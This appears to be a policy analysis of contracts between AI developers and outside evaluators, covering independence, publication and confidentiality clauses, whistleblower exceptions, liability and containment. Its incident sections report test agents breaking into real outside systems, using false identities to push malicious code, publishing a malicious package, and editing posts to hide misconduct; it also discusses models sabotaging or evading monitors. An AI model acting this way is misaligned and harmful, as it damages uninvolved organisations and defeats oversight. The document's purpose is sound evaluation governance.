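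An evaluator loses some control of its method if the developer knows the answers. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks, which can show whether the other tasks have leaked into training data. It reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't tell which tasks their model failed and train it to pass them.

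An evaluator should not assess its own earlier work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then tests them. If the controls fail, the firm has to report its own mistake. The risk is greater for a consulting firm that sells many services, but it also applies to an evaluator that advised a developer on its tests last year and reviews them this year.

The evaluator should write its own conclusions and decide how confidently to state them. SecureBio, for example, keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. The two sides should separately define the developer's right to check a draft for errors and confidential details. If the developer can change "we could not rule out serious harm" to "we found no serious harm", the evaluator's freedom to choose its method does little to protect its independence.

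### Would pooled money or assigned evaluators help?

Under all four arrangements in the table, a developer can still stop working with an evaluator it dislikes. Experts told Reuters they worried about the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Two common proposals for reducing developers' power over evaluators are to have developers pay into a shared fund and to have a third party assign an evaluator to each developer.

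An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund, into which leading AI companies would pool money. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to make the first contributions. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its fee. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and if it also chose which evaluators received money, evaluators might avoid offending the whole industry instead of one client. Contributors could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy, with a board that developers do not control, would be much safer.

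Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would not change who controls access to unreleased models. METR already has the main benefit of such a fund, since no AI company pays it, but it still depends on those companies for access. A developer could contribute generously to the fund and still give access only to the evaluators it found most agreeable.

If a third party assigns the evaluator, the developer no longer chooses who evaluates it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries already use independent auditors to check confidential information. Researchers have tested third-party assignment in pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid those auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes what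 happened when that system changed.

Over two years, the researchers compared factories under the old system with a randomly chosen group under a new one. In the new system, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

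Random assignment helps because an auditor gains no extra work by pleasing a client. But the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how well any one would work alone. A pool without random assignment or repeat checks might achieve much less.

Two competent AI evaluators may use different tools and get very different scores, whereas an inspector measuring factory smoke can return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of just a few dozen organisations worldwide, and only some of them can test for any particular danger. Random assignment could easily send a biology test to a team that specialises in hacking.

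An assigning body could avoid some of this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators for each type of danger and choosing at random among those available. Even if the biology list had only two evaluators, neither would win more work by being lenient. The body could sign master agreements with developers and evaluators in advance, so that assignment took a day or two instead of using up the access window. A second evaluator could rerun a small sample of the tests on the same checkpoint, similar to the inspectors' repeat tests in Gujarat.

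Developers would have to accept the evaluator assigned to them unless they objected on stated security grounds. They are unlikely to agree voluntarily, especially if the evaluator has just published a damaging report about them. Factories in Gujarat could not refuse, because the law already required an audit. Until a law requires audits for AI, a developer in a hurry can copy part of the system by naming two or three acceptable evaluators in advance, letting someone outside the company choose one, and paying the fee into an account the developer does not control.

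## Confidentiality terms: what the evaluator may publish

An evaluator that chooses its own tests and writes its own conclusions may still need the developer's permission to publish them. Outsiders rarely see the terms that govern publication, because those terms are usually confidential too. But in November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpted terms give the company more control over publication than it needs to protect its secrets.

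### OpenAI's clauses on publication

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. Two of them cover suppliers, and the third refers to researchers.

Under the first excerpt, a supplier may use its work for research, academic publication and teaching if the use is not commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The supplier must also submit the text for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it, even if it contains nothing confidential. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, lists no grounds for refusal and does not require OpenAI to give reasons.

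OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. That is reasonable, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those purposes. The missing deadline matters most around a launch, because if approval takes three weeks, the developer's system card may be the only public account of the evaluation when customers and journalists are paying most attention. SecureBio tries to avoid this by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

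The second excerpt defines confidential information, which has three parts:

- anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the supplier learns through the job
- the supplier's own "Work Product"
- the terms and conditions of the agreement

The confidentiality terms don't cover information that is already public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else.

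The excerpts don't define "Work Product", but in service contracts the term normally covers whatever the supplier produces for the job, which here would include test results, transcripts and the draft report. If an evaluator discovers that a model explains how to make a nerve agent when asked in verse, that discovery is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI learned of it from the evaluator.

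Because the terms are confidential too, an evaluator would need permission to tell readers that it had only five days or that OpenAI could block its report. OpenAI sometimes allows this. METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A less scrupulous evaluator could have left the note out, and readers would have assumed that the wording was entirely the evaluator's own.

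The third excerpt is less restrictive. Its duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may also publish noncommercial results without approval if they come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. The first excerpt gives a supplier no such freedom. An evaluator that can choose between a services contract and a research agreement should therefore compare their publication clauses before the fees.

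### What can an evaluator say about a checkpoint that is never released?

The first excerpt treats a model's outputs as confidential if the model is "non-public". This includes every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the supplier proposes to publish. The date of the test doesn't matter. Suppose a supplier tests the final checkpoint on 1 March and OpenAI releases it on 15 March. If the supplier proposes to publish on 14 March, the results are confidential because the model is non-public. If it proposes to publish on 15 March, they are no longer confidential for that reason, but the supplier still needs written approval.

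This works reasonably well for the version that customers get. But each snapshot counts separately, so an early checkpoint remains non-public after the launch, as does a helpful-only version unless OpenAI releases it too. The results that best show what a model could do without its safeguards may therefore stay confidential forever.

The definition restricts evaluators most when a company abandons a model or keeps it for its own staff. If an evaluator finds that a checkpoint sabotages the software that monitors it, and the developer decides not to release that checkpoint, the terms the evaluator signed determine what it can say.

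Under the supplier terms, the evaluator can't publish anything about the result without written permission, and the published wording sets no end date for this restriction. Under the terms with the two-year limit, an evaluator that received the information on 1 March 2027 could publish it from March 2029, unless it was a trade secret. American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A developer could easily argue that a training method qualifies. It would have a weaker case for the bare fact that a model sabotaged its monitor, but a small nonprofit may not want to fight a lawsuit over it.

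Under either set of terms, the evaluator could still publish the tests it had written before the job and any results it had obtained separately on public models. It could also recommend that all developers test for sabotage, but it couldn't explain why it had become so worried.

Secrecy about a dangerous model can do harm even if the developer never releases it, though less than if the public were using it. The developer's staff may go on using the model, and rivals may be training similar ones without knowing about the danger. A contract could let the evaluator publish a short statement if the developer has not released the checkpoint within, say, 90 days of the test. The statement would cover the kind of danger, the evaluator's confidence in the result and whether the developer still used the model, but not how the developer built it.

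OpenAI's newer pilots have not solved this problem. Transluce can study at least one internal-only model during its pilot but cannot publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will learn of any danger Transluce finds, but the public may not.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Legitimate reasons for withholding information differ in how long they require secrecy and how much of a report they apply to.

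Contracts usually need only to delay the publication of security flaws. If an evaluator finds a way for AI agents to hide from a company's monitors, publishing the details immediately could help someone exploit the flaw, but the danger shrinks once engineers fix it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the company 90 days before they publish. An evaluation contract could set a similar period and let the evaluator publish earlier if the company fixes the flaw sooner.

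Some information about biology and hacking has to stay secret for much longer, because no patch can protect people from a recipe for a more dangerous virus. SecureBio withholds such material after checking it against the BioTIER refusal set, a reference for hazardous biological content, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. An evaluator can usually withhold the hazardous details and still publish its conclusion. For example, it might report that the model correctly answered eight of ten questions about a dangerous procedure, but leave out the questions and answers.

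Trade secrets cause more arguments. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). A disputed report about OpenAI's Astra shows how this could happen. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". But if a developer did use such a technique, rivals would want to copy it, and evaluators would want to warn that they could no longer follow the model's reasoning.

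Both sides could get most of what they need if the evaluator described the effect of a confidential method without revealing the method itself. For example, the statement "We could follow much less of this model's reasoning than its predecessor's" is useful to the public but gives a competitor's engineers little help.

### Redaction instead of approval

A developer with the right to approve a report can block it by never answering. If the developer has only the right to redact, the report still comes out, perhaps with some passages removed. Redaction is therefore much better for the public, if the contract limits what the developer may remove.

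SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers have "no authority" to conceal a model's performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

However, this is SecureBio's own policy, and it doesn't bind a developer unless the developer signs a contract that includes it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of access and put SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish, NDTV reported. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used its approval power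 to hide a bad result, but SecureBio's policy would not prevent that.

Evaluators in Anthropic's second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

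The developers reached these positions after some hard bargaining. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

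Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones as they got to know each other. This is understandable, since a new evaluator might not recognise a trade secret, but a right to redact would protect the secrets just as well. Requiring approval also gives the least freedom to evaluators hired at short notice, because they are likely to be new to the company.

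OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. This position is narrower than the one in its 2025 excerpts. The table compares the published terms.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What it may remove | What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supplier terms, 2025 | Yes, by withholding written approval | Any confidential information, including the evaluator's own work | Contract terms only with permission | OpenAI |
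| SecureBio's policy | No | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions | SecureBio |
| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | NDTV |
| METR at Anthropic | No, for risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined material | Its objections to redactions, and limits on scope and access | NDTV |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No veto stated | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | The effect of redactions and refused attestations | Mowshowitz |
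| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | Transluce |

A good redaction clause can still fail if the two sides haven't decided who settles disagreements. In Transluce's pilot, disputes about redactions or access can go up to the Safety and Security Committee. A rushed evaluation needs a faster process. The two sides could name a lawyer or retired official in advance, bound by the same confidentiality terms, who would read the disputed passage and decide within two business days. They could also agree that the developer has five business days to request redactions and that silence counts as consent to publication.

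### Attestation of what employees say

According to Apollo's summary of its pilot, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's logs and publish what it found, subject to redaction. If it found no logs, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not the account.

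The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may have misremembered or may not have expected a casual remark to be published. But some of the most important things an employee can reveal, such as pressure to ignore a warning, may not be written down anywhere. OpenAI can keep those out of the report by declining to attest to them.

Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that OpenAI had declined one attestation unless Apollo could add that it concerned whether monitors were running during internal use. A contract should therefore let the evaluator name the subject of each refused attestation. It should also require the developer to answer each request within a few business days, so that the developer can't leave requests open until the report is due.

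### Why evaluators need to describe their own limits

Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. This right can matter more than the right to publish any single piece of evidence, because readers need to know what an evaluator could not see to interpret what it found.

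Suppose an evaluator reports finding no sabotage in 1,000 transcripts. Sabotage is probably rare if the evaluator chose them at random from 100,000, but the finding is very weak evidence of that if the developer chose them. If the confidentiality terms forbid the evaluator to mention who chose the transcripts, the published finding will be true but will mislead almost everyone who reads it.

An evaluator can usually describe the limits on its work without revealing the developer's trade secrets. Learning that an evaluator had four days or could not interview staff would not help a rival build a better model.

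METR has told readers about confidential material in several ways. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each place where this non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, and commented on whether Anthropic's planned redactions were appropriate. For the evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

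OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Reuters, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

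They also admitted worrying that a harsh report would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted it. No redaction clause would prevent such self-censorship, because OpenAI didn't have to ask for it. Because the investigators disclosed it, readers can consider whether a milder passage reflects the evidence or the investigators' caution.

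### How METR keeps secrets and publishes findings

Developers will accept wider publication rights more readily if they trust an evaluator to keep the rest confidential. METR has published much of its system for protecting confidential information, which uses six levels, from public to "internally siloed", to label documents and chat channels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including who built it and when the evaluation will take place.

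Each such model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on the evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. They keep their version of the testing software separate and secret.

METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry appearing on the display outside a meeting room, or a bet in a public prediction market that could reveal what someone knows about a coming release. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

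In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer should ask any evaluator for a similar account of its security failures, and should be more concerned if the evaluator claims to have had none.

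Some of METR's rules keep useful information from the public. Staff may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and METR treats confirming that it lacks access to a model as a leak. This protects developers, because a series of denials would reveal which model METR was testing. But the public may not find out when a developer hasn't given METR access. The developer's system card should state which outsiders tested the model, so that readers don't have to guess from an evaluator's silence.

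The same care helped METR publish its unusually broad *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it studied internal models and non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR negotiated agreements with the companies, gave each a private report and then published one report on the industry, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). The public report ran to more than 300 pages.

METR let participating companies approve which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control. A company could therefore withhold some of the evidence for a conclusion but could not change the conclusion itself. The same terms would also work well for a single rushed evaluation. The evaluator could give the developer a full private report before launch and publish a shorter one later. The private report would let the developer act on dangerous details that the public should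 not see, but it should not replace the public report.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Confidentiality also affects the developer's own employees, because an evaluator may rely on them to explain what it observes. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it would keep working with outside assessors. It has not published details of the breach.

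Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had attributed his firing to the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

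Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

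The Journal reported that OpenAI was looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra, and that its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs from the Hugging Face incident. Some of the researchers had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set them to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers denied sharing any with outsiders.

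Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. The disappearing messages make it harder because they could have supported either account. OpenAI may be keeping quiet for legal reasons or to protect its former employees' privacy, but its silence also leaves the remaining staff guessing what they aren't allowed to do.

That uncertainty harms evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In their letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request is modest, and a developer should meet it before any evaluator arrives.

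Anthropic told employees that they should share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architectures. An evaluation contract could require the developer to send all relevant staff a similar list, along with the approved channels for messages and calls. The developer should promise not to punish anyone who follows the list. Evaluators should refuse to use disappearing messages for the work, since a complete record protects them and the employees they talk to.

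### Exceptions for courts, regulators and whistleblowers

In the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, the only exception for dealing with the authorities allows an evaluator to disclose information when a law or court order requires it. The evaluator must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and must allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. The full contracts may have other exceptions.

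This suits a commercial lawsuit, where OpenAI would want to ask the judge to keep its secrets out of the public record. It doesn't help an evaluator that wants to warn a regulator before anyone has ordered it to speak. It could also cause trouble in a confidential investigation by alerting the developer.

Some laws limit what a confidentiality agreement can do. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. These protections are valuable but narrow, because a model can be very dangerous without anyone having broken a law.

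California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but not the staff of an outside evaluator. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An evaluator could use it, but its lawyers might hesitate if it had signed a broad non-disclosure agreement.

The contract should therefore contain its own exceptions:

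- **Courts.** The evaluator may obey a subpoena or court order. It tells the developer first, unless the law or the authority concerned forbids this.
- **Regulators.** The evaluator may report a suspected violation or a serious danger in confidence to named public bodies, without an order, the developer's permission or advance notice.
- **Whistleblowers.** Individual staff on either side may make the same reports, and neither organisation may punish them for it.
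- **People in danger.** If a test model gets into someone else's computer system, the evaluator may tell the owner enough to stop the intrusion and repair the damage.
- **Legal advice.** The evaluator may show the contract and the relevant findings to its own lawyer.

Developers may object that an inexperienced evaluator could send trade secrets to a government office that then leaks them. The contract can reduce that risk by requiring secure delivery and limiting each report to what the recipient needs. It should not require the evaluator to prove a danger before reporting it, because proof may depend on records that only the developer has.

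The whistleblower exception has to cover the evaluator's employees when their dispute is with their own employer, as well as when it is with the developer. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access to the developer's models may prefer to stay quiet about a finding, even when the specialist who made it thinks a regulator should know.

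## Liability terms: who answers when a test causes harm

In the spring and summer of 2026, models in outside tests broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Evaluators and developers therefore now have to agree in advance who pays for repairs if a test damages someone else's computer. A confidentiality clause can let the evaluator warn the computer's owner, but it doesn't specify who pays.

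The liability terms of evaluation contracts are not public. The excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 cover confidentiality and publication, and the terms between the testing firm Irregular and its customers remain private. Anyone drafting liability terms has to work from general legal principles and published accounts of tests that went wrong.

### The losses a test can cause

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover specified losses or legal claims that fall on the other. A cap limits how much the parties can claim from each other. Insurance moves a loss to an insurer, up to the policy's limit. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access.

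| Loss | Who bears it if the contract is silent | What can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to an outsider's systems | The outsider at first, then whichever of the two parties a court finds at fault | An indemnity or insurance; a cap does not bind the outsider |
| Leaked model access or data | The developer, unless the evaluator broke the contract or was careless | A cap, if it covers leaks; cyber insurance |
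| Breach of computer-misuse law | Whoever committed the offence | A safe harbor in law; an indemnity for civil claims, but rarely for criminal penalties |
| Breach of copyright or terms of use | The tester | The developer's safe harbor, for its own rights; an indemnity for claims by others |
| Breach of export-control law | Whoever made the transfer, and possibly both parties | Only a government can authorise the transfer; an indemnity may cover some costs |
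| A claim over a published finding | The evaluator, which pays for its own defence | A promise not to sue over good-faith findings; professional insurance |
| A missed danger | Usually the developer; the evaluator too, if it was careless | A cap on the developer's claims; an indemnity for claims by customers |

In commercial contracts, the liability cap often doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. An evaluator that thinks it can lose no more than its fee may therefore have unlimited liability if someone steals its login to a helpful-only model. A separate, higher cap for leaks, set at the amount of the evaluator's insurance, would limit that liability and still give the evaluator a strong reason to protect the model.

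Export rules can apply to an evaluator with an international team, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the same US office. The developer should say before work starts whether anything it will share is controlled, so the evaluator can choose its staff accordingly.

If an evaluator misses a danger, the developer that hired it is the most likely to bring a claim. Customers who never dealt with the evaluator usually find it hard to recover purely financial losses from it, though courts are more willing to allow claims when a careless safety inspection leads to physical injury. The work order should list what the evaluator will not test, so nobody can later treat five days of biology tests as a promise that the model was safe.

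Computer-misuse law is the least settled area of liability. A developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The act covers reckless damage and lets victims sue.

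Cohen and colleagues' argument has a gap, because the offence of reckless damage still requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A company that believed its test was sealed off could deny that intent. They cite a 1991 appeal ruling that upheld a conviction over a self-spreading program, and a 2021 case about a remote update that damaged cars. But in both cases, whoever released the software meant it to reach other people's computers, even if they did not mean to damage them. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI agent picks the target.

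Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises a similar problem, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, but victims may find an ordinary civil claim simpler. They would have to show that an organisation owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. The law firm Lowenstein suggests that breach of a website's terms of use may be the most immediate claim.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them. The record can help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it could also hurt the company if it shows that staff knew about a serious gap and went ahead anyway.

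### The incidents at AISI and Irregular

The incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August 2026 happened during hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and at Irregular.

AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of its 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

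AISI identified several causes. It had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and some of its instructions wrongly made the task look impossible by permitted means. Its staff had also been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. Nobody was watching the evaluation live, but general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. It also notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report on 4 August.

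In tests at Irregular, models were connected to the internet by mistake. They were supposed to attack a simulated network and were told they had no internet access. A fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

The intrusions at Irregular went unnoticed for much longer than those at AISI. Anthropic began checking its old test transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It could not reach the third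 at first. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

Meta confirmed in August that it was also affected, The Record reported, and Google followed in September. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, since one faulty test environment explains all four companies' disclosures. This is a fair account of the cause, and it means that a single mistake by an evaluator can expose several developers to claims at once.

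The blame is harder to divide. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said neither side had known about it. It also said both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### Containment and notification clauses

Each of these failures suggests a term for the work order.

| Clause | What went wrong | What to require |
|---|---|---|
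| Authorised targets | Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website | A list of permitted addresses, a ban on attacking anything else and a check of invented names before each run |
| Internet access | Irregular had a connection that nobody intended; AISI allowed broad access | No connection without written approval from both sides, and a test of the block before the model starts |
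| Credentials | At AISI, an OpenAI model reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public | Short-lived credentials for each run, and a ban on using any found outside the simulation |
| Monitoring | Nobody noticed the intrusions from Irregular's tests for weeks or months | Live monitoring, with a named person on duty |
| Stop conditions | AISI stopped its tests quickly once alerted, but the activity had begun three days earlier | An automatic stop when a model contacts an unlisted address, and a rehearsed shutdown |
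| Notification | OpenAI heard from AISI six days after AISI detected the activity | A first warning within 24 hours, to the developer and to any outsider at risk |

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, also recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdowns. It warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In Irregular's tests, the prompt probably made matters worse, because models working on the premise that they were offline treated real systems as simulated.

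Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because most of what the model is supposed to do looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six among 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

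Software can check where a model's traffic is going more easily than it can judge whether the model's behaviour is suspicious, so an alarm for unlisted addresses should catch many of these cases. It would miss abuse of a permitted site. If agents need to download tools from GitHub, for example, the evaluator should stop them from creating accounts or posting there.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. The developer and evaluator can make exceptions for those tests, but someone then has to check the set-up carefully. Irregular says such evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. It did not blame the short deadline for its mistake, but a firm that has to run thousands of simulations in two days has little time to inspect its network first. The work order should set aside a day for this inspection before testing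 begins.

A contract could copy the notification timetable in the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules, which Mondaq summarises as an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. AISI's notice to OpenAI would have missed the first two deadlines if they had run from 28 July, although staff may not have found the two actions by OpenAI's model until later in their review. Early warnings will sometimes contain mistakes, but waiting can be worse. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

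The developer may need the facts quickly to meet its own legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's law is less likely to apply. Its reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

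A notification clause should also cover faults found in another customer's test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and its actual network settings. An evaluator that later discovered a serious fault would have to tell every customer whose tests had used that environment, and check their past runs on request. Such a clause would have helped Irregular's other customers, since Anthropic happened to be the one that found the problem.

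The agents under test should not be able to change these records. At AISI, after someone challenged one agent's public posts, the agent edited them to make them look harmless. Lowenstein recommends considering separate logs that an agent cannot alter.

Both organisations have since changed how they work. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's set-up more clearly with customers and to publish a white paper on safe practice.

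### A $150,000 test that does $2 million of damage

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $150,000 to test a new model's hacking abilities, and their contract limits what either can claim from the other to the amount of that fee. The evaluator leaves the network open by mistake, and the developer's staff don't check it. The model gets out and damages the systems of a logistics company, which loses $2 million.

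The logistics company never agreed to the cap, so it can sue for the whole $2 million. Suppose a court finds the developer and the evaluator equally at fault and lets the logistics company collect the full sum from either, as the law in many places allows. Without a cap, whichever one paid could recover half from the other, so each would end up paying $1 million.

The cap changes this result if it also covers claims for a share of the damages. If the logistics company collected from the evaluator, the evaluator could recover only $150,000 from the developer and would have to pay the remaining $1.85 million itself, which is more than 12 times its fee. The cap could therefore bankrupt a small evaluator that had insisted on it for protection.

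| Contract terms | If the victim collects from the evaluator | If the victim collects from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | Each pays $1 million | Each pays $1 million |
| Mutual cap at the fee | Evaluator pays $1.85 million, developer $150,000 | Evaluator pays $150,000, developer $1.85 million |
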